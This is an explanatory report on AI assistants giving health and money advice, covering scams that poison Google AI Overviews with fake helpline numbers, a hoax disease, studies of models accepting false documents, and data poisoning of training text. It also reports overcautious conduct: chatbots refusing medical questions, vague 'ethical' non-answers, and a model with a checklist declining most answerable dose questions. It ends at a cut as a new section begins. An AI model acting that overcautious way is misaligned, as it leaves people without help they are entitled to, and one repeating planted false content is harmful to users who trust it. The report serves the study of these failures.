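People also use AI summaries to check whether someone is genuine. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that an Oregon man and an accomplice allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women who believed he was a professional American football player. According to the FBI, manipulated AI Overviews helped to convince them. In New Zealand, an overview described a scam email as genuine in July 2025. Consumer NZ complained that Google bears no liability for such losses, which fall on the victim or the victim's bank. Couch-Friedman, who takes up travellers' complaints, finds that banks and card companies now refund them less often.

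In the most recent count of these campaigns, three Israeli security researchers detected active ones against 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and the American banks Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo. Many of the call centres offer to do what the caller wants but charge far more than the official price. Some of the tax-refund firms that Which? found in assistants' answers do the same legally. The researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). Google replied that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its programme that pays people who find security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because its models' answers vary between queries.

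Variation between answers is a poor reason to close a report of a fake number. If the number appears in 5% of answers to a question and 10,000 people ask it, about 500 of them will see the number. An investigator who asks the same question ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it.

Legally, these are source errors, so Google and OpenAI can argue that somebody else supplied the number.

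### Why false pages get through

Both deceptions exploit questions that few accurate pages answer. In 2018, Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd, who studied search engines, called this lack of information a "data void". Before the hoax became known, anyone who searched for "bixonimania" could find only what its inventors had written.

Searches for telephone numbers are less obviously a void, since most companies have a number. But many companies prefer customers to use an app. Hannon found that the number on her ticket was disconnected, then waited over an hour in an online queue behind 47 people. For a narrow question, such as how to correct a name on a booking, the official website may have no page that gives a number, while a fraudster can write a page for exactly that question. The only correct answer for Swiggy is that it has no helpline, and an assistant that searches as though one exists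 is unlikely to give that answer.

The fake papers also followed the format of real research. The abstract of *Bixonimania* reports a randomised trial with a control group and statistically significant results. It mentions the impossible skin types, but the made-up participants and Sideshow Bob appear later in the paper. A model given only selected passages could receive the abstract and none of the most obvious jokes. The *Cureus* paper suggests that human readers can miss them the same way.

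Agreement between pages can also mislead. In *The AI Slop Loop*, search consultant Lily Ray offers what she calls a working theory of how this happens. One AI-written article invents a detail, other automated sites copy it, and soon an assistant can find several pages that all seem to confirm it. Fraudsters can create the same effect deliberately by posting one number in many places. Reusing a number for several companies could also expose them. Royal Caribbean, Disney and Princess are unlikely to share a helpline, so a number listed for all three should be treated as suspect. A system that checks only one company at a time would miss the overlap and count the repeated listings as confirmation.

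### Experiments with wrong documents

Several research teams have deliberately given models false text and counted how often the models accepted it. The models were not searching the live web in these experiments.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on more than 1,200 questions in six subjects, including drug dosages. The accompanying documents contained altered answers, some slightly wrong and some absurd. The models replaced their own correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. They were less likely to do so when the false answer was far from the truth, and more likely when their confidence in their original answer was low. A dose that is wrong by half may therefore be more likely to be repeated than one that is wrong by a factor of a hundred. Models had no earlier information about bixonimania to compare with the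 page.

The effect of a false page also depends on the other documents the model reads. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave models common health questions along with different mixtures of helpful, harmful and deliberately deceptive documents. The deceptive documents made the answers much worse, but the damage was considerably smaller when helpful documents were included. This supports ranking good sources higher, though doing so helps little in a data void, where few or no good sources exist.

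In *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on false medical claims in different kinds of text. The models accepted about 32% of the claims overall, but nearly half of those in hospital discharge notes and only about 9% of those in Reddit posts. Trust in a clinical tone probably explains part of this difference. However, the Reddit posts contained familiar health myths, which the models may have seen debunked many times during training, whereas the researchers had newly inserted the errors in the hospital notes.

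Warning a model reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. In an earlier study, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one fabricated detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist. Six models repeated or elaborated on the fabrication in 66% of their answers on average. Telling the models to use only validated information and admit uncertainty cut this to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Because the false detail was in the question, the study is closer to somebody asking about bixonimania by name than to an assistant finding the disease on its own.

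False text can also do damage during training. When Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation, the model made more harmful medical claims but did as well as before on standard tests. They caught about 92% of the harmful content by comparing the model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. This kind of check suits invented diseases well because the database would have no entry for them.

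*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, from the marketing software company Ahrefs, describes a rougher test on working assistants. They were asked 56 questions about an invented brand, Xarumei, many of which assumed events that had never happened. Two versions of ChatGPT handled 53 or 54 of them correctly, often by using the brand's website and replying that what the question described did not exist. Perplexity failed about 40%. Copilot handled neutral questions but did badly on leading ones. The subject was paperweights, so the scores may not carry over to medicines, but they suggest that the choice of assistant matters a lot.

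Declining to answer would be the safest response in a data void, but assistants have often been bad at it. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked them to identify the originals. Fortune (2025) reports that the tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong overall, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. According to Columbia Journalism Review, they tended to give a definite wrong answer when they should have declined.

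Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models people use today. The experiments also concern medicine or general facts, so the fraud cases are still the better evidence on money advice.

### Whether the citations support the answer

A reader could try to catch false pages by opening the links, but this works only if the linked pages contain the claims. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, a tool that measures how well cited sources support medical answers. It uses a second model to judge the support, and its judgments matched those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

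The researchers ran it on seven models and 800 medical questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. Some models could search, and others had to produce references from memory. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements were still unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

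Together, those two results suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only 24% of four-statement answers would be fully supported, and fewer of the longer ones. In fact, about half of the answers were fully supported. Some answers are probably well sourced throughout while others contain several unsupported statements, so checking one link gives a reader some evidence about the rest of the answer.

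Newer measurements don't show a clear improvement. Agnoli and colleagues measured 57% for AI Overviews, lower than GPT-4o's 70%, though the questions and the standard of proof differed.

### Restricting assistants to approved sites

The obvious safeguard is to let an assistant read only approved sites, such as those of health services, medicines regulators and established medical publishers. Such a list would have excluded the blog posts and preprints about bixonimania, and most of the review sites and message boards where fraudsters post fake helpline numbers.

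A list of approved websites might not have excluded the *Cureus* paper. *Cureus* articles appear in PubMed Central, the US government's free archive of medical research, which many people would readily approve. The Israeli researchers also found scam posts on government and university websites, and Couch-Friedman describes the same problem. Approving a whole website because a respectable institution owns it is therefore risky. A safer list would name particular collections of pages that an editor maintains, but it would take more work and cover less.

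The case for a list is strongest for telephone numbers, because each company is the authority on its own number. Ray and Blumenthal told The Washington Post that Google should take numbers only from the vetted business information it already holds. Ray would also stop showing AI Overviews for such searches. Users would lose little, although the ordinary results underneath can also be fraudulent, and small firms with no verified entry would become harder to reach. The database would also need to record when a company, such as Swiggy, has no helpline.

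No single source is the authority on all health questions, so limiting an assistant to approved sites loses more coverage than it does for helpline numbers. An approved site will probably cover ibuprofen and lisinopril, but it may well have nothing on a rare disease, a herbal supplement or a medicine sold under a foreign brand name. Suppose an assistant is asked 1,000 health questions and false pages spoil 20 of its answers. With an approved list, it finds material for only 850 of the questions, and false pages spoil two answers. The list has prevented 18 bad answers but left 150 people with no answer. That trade is worthwhile if those people ring a pharmacist, but not if they ask another assistant that has no list.

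Approved sources can also be slow. On 16 June 2020, researchers at Oxford announced that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced deaths among severely ill Covid-19 patients. They posted a preprint six days later, and a peer-reviewed journal published the results in mid-July. An assistant limited to peer-reviewed journals would have missed the finding for a month. One that could also read British government pages would have had it on the first day, because the government approved the treatment that afternoon. How much a list of approved sources delays new information depends largely on whether it includes the organisations that act first.

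A list of approved sites does not prevent errors or omissions when the assistant writes its answer. If those sites contain nothing relevant, the model can still answer from its training data, which may include the pages the list was meant to exclude, and users would not see that this had happened. The restriction works only if the assistant also declines to answer when its search finds nothing relevant.

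## Medication and dosing questions: tests of drug answers and a bromide poisoning

Even an assistant that reads only approved sites can give someone the wrong dose. The page may be correct, but the right dose depends on the person and the product, and a short summary tends to give one figure, usually the one for a healthy adult. Children's doses often depend on age or weight. People with weak kidneys clear many drugs slowly and need less of them, and one medicine can change how much of another is safe. In Britain, 5 ml of children's paracetamol contains 120 mg or 250 mg, depending on the bottle, so an answer in millilitres is safe only if the assistant knows which bottle the parent has.

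### A worked example from an American label

Tylenol Extra Strength is an American brand of paracetamol, known in the US as acetaminophen. Its label allows adults two 500 mg caplets every six hours, but no more than six caplets in 24 hours. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes these limits from DailyMed, the US government's database of drug labels. Two caplets every six hours would come to eight a day, or 4,000 mg, so a summary that leaves out the daily limit of 3,000 mg allows too much.

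Suppose a man with toothache takes two caplets at 7 am, 1 pm and 7 pm, then asks an assistant at 1 am whether he can take two more. He has already taken 3,000 mg, the label's limit for 24 hours, so he has to wait until 7 am, when the first dose drops out of the total. Two more caplets could still seem acceptable, because six hours have passed since his last dose, two caplets is a normal dose, and his new total would be exactly 4,000 mg, the general adult daily maximum that a page might give.

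A search could also bring up the wrong label. The daily limit is 3,250 mg for regular-strength Tylenol and generally eight tablets, or 4,000 mg, for British packs of 500 mg paracetamol. One dose over the American limit would probably not harm a healthy man. The risk is greater if he weighs little, drinks heavily, has liver disease or is also taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol, and he mentions none of these in his question.

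When Kousar and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a question from Reddit, it approved taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. The total was within the daily limit of 4,000 mg, but each dose was twice the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg.

### Copilot's drug answers in 2023

In April 2023, two months after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, German researchers asked it ten common patient questions about each of the 50 drugs most prescribed to American outpatients. The chatbot, now called Copilot, searched the web and cited the pages it used. Andrikyan, Sametinger and colleagues published the results as *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines* in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in October 2024.

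The researchers split the 500 answers into 1,727 statements and compared them with the patient information on drugs.com, a reference website. Completeness was the share of the reference statements that an answer covered, whether or not it got them right. Accuracy was the share of those covered statements that the answer got right, with half credit for partly right ones. The median score was 100% on both measures. The averages were lower, at 77% for completeness and 89% for accuracy, because a minority of answers did badly. About a quarter of the answers contained at least one statement that was wrong or only partly right.

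The method probably made the chatbot look better than it was, because drugs.com was also the chatbot's most-cited source, with 26% of all citations. The researchers were therefore partly comparing the answers with the site they came from. They also did not score the accuracy of statements that had no counterpart on drugs.com.

Accuracy was lowest, at 73% on average, for the question about taking a drug with kidney failure. When asked about the diuretic hydrochlorothiazide, the chatbot discussed using it to treat kidney failure but did not address whether someone with kidney failure could take it. For the diabetes drug metformin, it gave outdated limits for people with reduced kidney function. American regulators revised those limits in 2016, but old pages can stay on trusted sites for years.

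The answers were also hard to read. They averaged 37 out of 100 on a standard readability formula based on word and sentence length, a score that corresponds to American college level.

Seven raters in the study judged whether 20 answers could harm a patient who followed them. In 66% of the 140 ratings, the rater judged that the answer could cause harm, and in 22% that it could cause severe harm or death (95% confidence interval for severe harm, 10% to 40%). The raters considered harm highly likely in only 3% of cases. Three of the researchers had picked the 20 answers for being inaccurate, incomplete or potentially dangerous. The seven raters were the study's own authors, including those three.

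These 20 answers were 4% of the total. If the other 480 were all harmless, the 22% would be about 0.9% of all answers, but nobody rated those 480, so the real share could be higher. Microsoft has changed the underlying models since 2023, so these figures don't describe Copilot today.

### Newer tests

Members of the same group later tested Copilot and Gemini on 20 cancer drugs that patients take by mouth, often at home. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* (Sametinger, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers, collected in June 2024, with fact sheets that a German university hospital uses in routine care. Copilot cited web pages, but Gemini gave no sources, so it is unknown whether Gemini searched the web.

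Accuracy averaged 93% for Copilot and 98% for Gemini, but completeness averaged only 60% and 69%. Both chatbots left out the most when asked what precautions to take, where a gap could well be dangerous. Gemini also had a feature that compared a finished answer with Google results and highlighted passages in orange if the results differed or contained nothing relevant. All 185 orange passages that the researchers could check against the fact sheets were correct, so a patient who relied on the colours would have doubted good advice.

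*A real‐world analysis of AI chatbot performance for medicines information* (Yorkston, 2026) compared Copilot and Gemini with a medicines information service, where specialist pharmacists research questions about drugs. Incomplete answers were also the main problem here. An earlier conference abstract, *A real-world analysis of AI chatbot performance for medicines information enquiries*, reports that only 6 of 40 answers were correct and complete enough to start managing a patient, and 28 were incomplete. None of the 40 carried a high risk of harm. Twelve led the researchers to look again at what the pharmacists had written, so the chatbots may sometimes have raised a point the specialists had missed. Copilot normally searches the web, but it is unclear whether Gemini did so in this study.

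*Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* tested the three assistants in Thai, with four questions in each category. All three did poorly on questions about children's medicines and about which forms of a drug are available. Only Copilot cited sources, which included Britain's National Health Service and Pantip, a Thai web forum.

Even tools for doctors make dosing errors. OpenEvidence is a medical search assistant that its maker claims almost two-thirds of American physicians use. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports that it recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medicine and answered a question about managing a miscarriage with research that did not apply.

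Studies comparing such tools with general-purpose assistants disagree. In a study of 30 drug questions, summarised by Pharmacy Times (2026), OpenEvidence scored 17.8 out of 25 and ChatGPT 15.7. But eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a comparison in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all beat OpenEvidence on 100 questions from physicians, some about medicines. Newer general models may explain the reversal, though the questions and scoring also differed. In October, the clinical AI company Doximity, which has an obvious interest in the result, reported that popular general models get doses wrong, some dangerously, and that its own dose-checking tool did better (Hughes, 2026, *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*).

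Kousar and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence on dosing. They collected 230 questions about adult doses of paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. Two people used the drug labels to sort the questions into 74 where the dose was allowed, 114 where it was not, and 42 that lacked a fact needed to decide. Eight models then answered each question five times, without searching the web.

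The models got between 45% and 62% of the questions right. Answering "no" every time would have scored 50%. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the test, scored 55%. It approved 15% of the forbidden doses, rejected 48%, and mostly treated the rest as questions with missing information. Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, approved 61% of the forbidden doses. Asking GPT-5.6 Terra again would rarely have exposed a mistake, because it gave its most common answer 94% of the time.

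A forbidden dose in this test is one that breaks the label's rules, and many such doses would do no lasting damage. The models also had to choose one of three answers and explain it in a sentence or two, so they could not ask for the missing fact, which a chatbot might do.

Each of these tests can estimate how often a system gives a bad answer to a particular set of questions. Nobody in the tests took any medicine, so they can't show whether a patient would believe, check or act on a bad answer.

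### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), a case report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, describes a 60-year-old man who did act on what he had read. He had no psychiatric history, and came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. A blood test seemed to show too much chloride, but his other results did not fit. Many laboratories use a method that can register bromide as chloride. After consulting poison control specialists, the doctors concluded that he probably had bromism, or bromide poisoning. Bromism may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide.

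Within a day the man was hallucinating and had tried to escape. The doctors held him involuntarily and treated him with intravenous fluids and an antipsychotic. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital, and two weeks after he left he was still well without the antipsychotic.

Once he had improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. Having studied nutrition at college, he decided to experiment on himself by eliminating chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

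The delay before he fell ill is typical of bromide, which builds up in the body. The body takes roughly 12 days to clear half of a dose, so someone who takes the same amount every day eventually carries about 17 days' worth. Avoiding chloride increases the buildup because the kidneys then retain more bromide. Salt solution given through a drip supplies chloride, so the kidneys excrete more bromide.

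The doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not establish how the man had worded his question or whether he had received a warning. From the dates, they inferred that he had used either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. He had read that bromide could replace chloride, but they thought this probably referred to other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. GPT-3.5 noted that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Some retellings go beyond what the case report establishes. In Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, for example, the chatbot suggests that he swap his table salt for sodium bromide.

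It is also unknown whether ChatGPT searched the web. GPT-3.5 could not at the time, but paying users of GPT-4 had a browsing tool for part of the period. ChatGPT therefore seems more likely to have answered from its training alone, and no one has identified a web page as the source.

If the man's answer resembled the one the doctors received, the assistant's main fault was not asking what the substitute was for. That question would have exposed the danger, because sodium bromide can replace chlorine products in uses such as hot tubs, but nobody should season food with it.

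OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. The company also said it was training its products to encourage people to seek professional advice. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots, and none made the same mistake (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*). He found their answers to this and other common health questions good but incomplete. The test was informal, but it suggests this error has become less common.

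The case shows that a person can be seriously harmed after consulting a chatbot, even if the chatbot was only part of the cause. Like the Guardian's examples, it doesn't show how common such problems are. Doctors are more likely to publish a strange poisoning than an ordinary overdose of painkillers, so case reports are a poor guide to which errors hurt the most people.

### Safeguards for questions about medicines

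An assistant could take its answers from official labels. Kousar and colleagues tested something close to this by giving the models a sheet of label facts along with each question. In a separate condition, they gave the models a checklist, which told them to check the strength, earlier doses, timing, 24-hour total and any missing information. The results for GPT-5.6 Terra were:

| What the model received | Correct answers | Forbidden doses approved | Missing information recognised |
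|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| Question and checklist | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| Question and label facts | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| All three | 62.2% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

The label facts made all eight models more accurate overall, but GPT-5.6 Terra approved as many forbidden doses as before. Six of the eight also became worse at identifying questions that lacked a necessary fact. Perhaps a model given clear rules is more likely to apply them even when it has too little information about the person. The same could happen when a search finds exactly the right label.

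Andrikyan and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which the system searches only validated patient information and quotes it word for word. This would prevent most writing errors, but the man with toothache would still have to add up his own doses. It also offers little to people whose medicine has no approved label. *Search Engines and Generative Artificial Intelligence Integration* records an early version of Google's AI search recommending a website for semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, although the American association of pharmacy boards lists the site as "Not Recommended". A buyer can't use an official label to work out how much to inject from a vial of uncertain strength.

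Requiring an assistant to ask follow-up questions is a direct way to get the missing facts. For a painkiller, the assistant would need to know the product and strength, the times and amounts of recent doses, and the facts about the patient that a pharmacist would ask for. The checklist results are indirect evidence that this could help. The checklist reduced wrong approvals in all eight models and made all eight better at recognising missing information, but it only told them what to check. The researchers left to future work whether models can ask useful follow-up questions.

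Ordinary software could do the arithmetic once the assistant has the facts, but on its own it often can't extract those facts from questions as people write them. The researchers' simple program for extracting doses and times could process only 38 of the 230 questions, and it got about a third of those right. A language model that prompted users for each number separately might supply the program's inputs, though the study did not test this combination.

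Some medication questions need immediate human help. Someone who has taken too much paracetamol may feel fairly well for a day while the drug damages their liver, and the antidote works best within about eight hours. An assistant should therefore send them to a poison centre or emergency care before asking a long list of questions. Americans can call a national poison line at any hour. In Britain, members of the public can use NHS 111, because the national poisons service advises health professionals. A pharmacist can usually answer less urgent questions, such as whether two tablets interact, without an appointment. These studies did not measure how many people follow such referrals, so their benefit is uncertain.

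An assistant can also refuse to answer. In 2023, Google's chatbot refused medical questions so regularly that Andrikyan and colleagues left it out of their study. A year later, Gemini refused 9 of the 240 requests in the cancer drug test, but in four of those cases it answered the same question on another attempt. Sametinger and colleagues point out that inconsistent refusals can mislead users, who may take an answer as a sign that the chatbot is sure. A vague answer can have a similar effect to a refusal. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 test on drug treatment, Gemini Advanced 2.0 often avoided giving a specific answer on ethical grounds.

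The dosing test gives a rough estimate of how many correct answers a model loses by being too cautious. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly approved 26 of the 114 forbidden doses when given only the questions, and none when given the checklist too. But with the checklist it kept replying that it needed more information, so the number it got right of the 188 questions with a definite answer fell from 114 to 31. That reply was at least safe when the dose was forbidden, but when the dose was allowed it could leave someone in pain unnecessarily or lead them to skip a prescribed dose they needed. When given the label facts as well as the checklist, the model recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy but wrongly approved 17 forbidden doses.

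## ChatGPT Health and the boundary of medical device law

An assistant that could read a patient's medical records would already have many of the facts missing from those dosing questions. OpenAI launched one, ChatGPT Health, on 7 January 2026. But the more data an assistant has about a person, the harder it is for its maker to argue that it offers only general information, which is the argument that keeps most health websites and chatbots outside medical device law.

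### What ChatGPT Health does

At launch, users could connect ChatGPT Health to Apple Health, apps such as MyFitnessPal and, in the US, medical records with lab results, visit summaries and clinical history. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) gives "How's my cholesterol trending?" as a typical question. The company wrote that the product supports medical care without replacing it and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

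ChatGPT Health can use the user's own data and can search the web, but OpenAI does not promise that it will search for every question.

OpenAI first offered ChatGPT Health to a small group of users from a waiting list. It excluded the UK, the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and gave no reason. In July it opened the product to American adults under the name Health in ChatGPT. The early users had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the product's separate space, so OpenAI now lets ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation. In July, ChatGPT asked permission by default before using them. For connections made since September, the usual default is "Allow low-risk actions", according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* (2026). This setting appears to let ChatGPT read the records without asking each time. OpenAI does not use the records to target advertisements.

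Users can now select a lab result and get an explanation without typing a question. ChatGPT can also send an update automatically when new records arrive or when it detects a new trend in Apple Health data. Both features matter to whether ChatGPT Health is legally a medical device.

### Why the maker's intention matters

Whether a product is a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use its maker states or implies. A kitchen thermometer and a fever thermometer may contain the same sensor, but only the fever thermometer is sold for detecting illness. Similarly, a general-purpose assistant can answer a question about ibuprofen without becoming a medical device.

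If software is legally a medical device, the company may have to produce evidence of safety before selling it, run a quality system and report serious incidents. These duties are separate from the questions of whether an injured user is owed compensation and whether a chatbot is practising medicine without a licence.

### The American test

In the US, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Congress excluded several kinds of software from this definition in 2016. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on two of them, clinical decision support software and wellness products. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did so without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. They add that neither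 document specifically mentions artificial intelligence. However, the decision support guidance, which the FDA reissued on 29 January, lists "AI/ML techniques" among the possible bases for a recommendation.

Decision support software is exempt only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as continuous glucose monitor readings. It must work from medical information, which can include a single lab result. It must make recommendations to a health care professional, and it must let that professional independently review the basis for them. ChatGPT Health cannot use this exemption because its users are patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One of its examples is a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from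 meals, blood glucose and planned exercise.

The exemption is limited to professionals because it relies on their judgement. A doctor who reads a recommendation to change a drug can look up the trial behind it and notice that nobody in the trial had kidney disease. Few patients could do that. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify either, because the FDA reasons that doctors would have no time to check it. OpenAI also sells a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, so whether the same answer from the same model counts as a device function could depend on whether a doctor or a patient reads it.

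Congress also excluded software that stores or displays lab results with background information, unless the maker intends it to interpret or analyse them. If a woman connects her records and selects an ALT result of 38, ChatGPT could show her the number and explain that ALT is a liver enzyme without losing this exclusion. It would probably lose the exclusion if it told her that 38 is high for a woman, has risen since last year and may indicate fatty liver disease. Even then, it would be a device only if OpenAI also intended one of the medical uses in the basic definition. OpenAI would find it hard to deny that it intends some interpretation, because its launch post lists "interpreting data from wearables and wellness apps" among the tasks people need help with.

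The wellness rules give OpenAI more room. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a device, so ChatGPT can recommend a brisk walk after dinner. The FDA also chooses not to enforce device rules against low-risk products that relate a healthy lifestyle to certain chronic diseases (Congressional Research Service, 2026). However, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) excludes products whose interface or functions refer to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, or offer treatment guidance. An explanation of a high ALT result could easily do all three. This list of exclusions comes directly after a passage on sensors that estimate values such as blood pressure, so OpenAI could argue that the list does not apply to a chatbot.

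Even if ChatGPT Health is a device, the FDA may not enforce device rules against it. Under its policy on mobile medical apps, the agency does not intend to enforce those rules against apps that turn a checklist of symptoms into possible conditions and advice on when to see a doctor. ChatGPT Health does much the same thing, though it covers far more questions and can read the user's records. When the January guidance came out, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, similarly told Fox Business that companies whose software simply provides information could do so without FDA regulation.

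### The British and European tests

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software that its maker intends for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, treatment or alleviation of disease. The maker's label, instructions and promotional material show what it intends. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces the regulations, wrote in a 2023 blog post that a language model is likely to be a medical device if its developer directs it at medical purposes, while a general-purpose model is unlikely to be one if its developer makes no medical claims for it.

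The EU's Medical Device Regulation uses a similar definition and adds prediction and prognosis. The software must also do more than store, transmit or search data, and must do so for the benefit of individual patients. An outside body must generally assess software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment before it is sold. Under Britain's older rules, many makers of such software can still certify it themselves.

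Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice support different answers to whether ChatGPT Health is a medical device. *Brain Products* (2012) concerned a system that recorded electrical activity in the brain and that its maker did not sell for medical use. The court held that such a product is a medical device only if the maker intends a medical purpose. In *Snitem* (2017), it held that hospital software which checked a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses was a device, even though it did not act on the body. ChatGPT performs much the same check when someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with the medicines in their records.

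OpenAI does not offer the connected product in the UK or the EU, so these tests currently apply there only to ordinary ChatGPT. A British user can still paste a lab report into it.

### Whether the disclaimer is enough

OpenAI can argue from *Brain Products* that the maker decides what a product is for, and that OpenAI has ruled out diagnosis and treatment. But in its guidance on borderline products, the MHRA rejects a general disclaimer if the maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. American regulations also let the FDA infer a product's intended use from its design and distribution, as well as from what the company writes.

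The disclaimer is also narrower than the law, because it mentions diagnosis and treatment but not monitoring. In Britain and the EU, monitoring a disease is enough to make software a medical device. Suppose a man with diabetes connects his records, and ChatGPT compares each new blood sugar result with earlier ones and alerts him when they rise. ChatGPT would not have diagnosed or treated anything, but it would be hard to call this anything but monitoring.

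A better defence is that ChatGPT Health educates people. Someone who reads an explanation of a cholesterol result before seeing a doctor may ask better questions, and for many results that is probably all that happens. The defence is weakest when the software flags a change unprompted, because the user may then rely on the alert to decide whether to see a doctor at all. The disclaimer therefore helps OpenAI's case but does not settle whether the software is a medical device. In the US, the practical outcome depends more on whether the FDA chooses to enforce its rules.

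### A test with 60 medical scenarios

The case for enforcement depends partly on how well ChatGPT Health recognises serious illness. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested this within weeks of the launch. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes 60 scenarios written by clinicians, covering 21 areas of medicine. The researchers ran each scenario in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and access to care, which produced 960 responses. Three physicians had set the correct urgency for each scenario using guidelines from 56 medical societies, according to TechBriefly's *ChatGPT Health fails to triage 52% of true emergencies* (2026). It is unknown whether ChatGPT Health searched the web during the test.

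ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of its responses to emergencies. It handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly, but it told some patients who needed an emergency department to get an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. It gave this advice to patients whose breathing was about to fail and to patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* quotes Ramaswamy as saying that the product struggled where "the danger is not immediately obvious".

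The study also gives figures of 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies. *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (epocrates, 2026) presents these as error rates, but they are almost certainly the shares that ChatGPT Health got right. No level of care is more urgent than an emergency, so every mistake on an emergency is an under-triage, and the 52% under-triage rate and 48% add up to 100%. If the 35% works the same way, the product recommended more care than needed in about 65% of non-urgent cases. It therefore tended to recommend a middle level of care whatever the urgency, rather than simply too little.

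ChatGPT Health was also much more likely to change its recommendation, usually to less urgent care, when a friend or relative in the scenario played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7). If the chance of such a change were 10% without the comment, it would be about 57% with it. Messages directing suicidal users to crisis support appeared inconsistently. The researchers found no significant effect of race or gender.

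The 52% figure is less precise than 960 responses might suggest, because the 16 versions of a scenario describe the same illness, and a model that misjudges one version will probably misjudge most of them. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) gives the unrounded figure as 51.6%. If every emergency appeared in all 16 versions, as few as four emergency scenarios could produce that rate (33 of 64 responses), and consistent failure on two of them would account for nearly all of it. The test may have included more emergencies. Either way, the result is good evidence that ChatGPT Health missed certain emergencies repeatedly, but weak evidence about the share of all emergencies it would miss.

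OpenAI told the Guardian that it welcomed independent research and keeps updating the model, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. That objection is partly fair, because the researchers gave the assistant a complete case and graded its recommendation, whereas in a real conversation it could ask whether a breathless patient can finish a sentence. But real conversations can also produce worse results than written tests.

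### What happened when members of the public used chatbots

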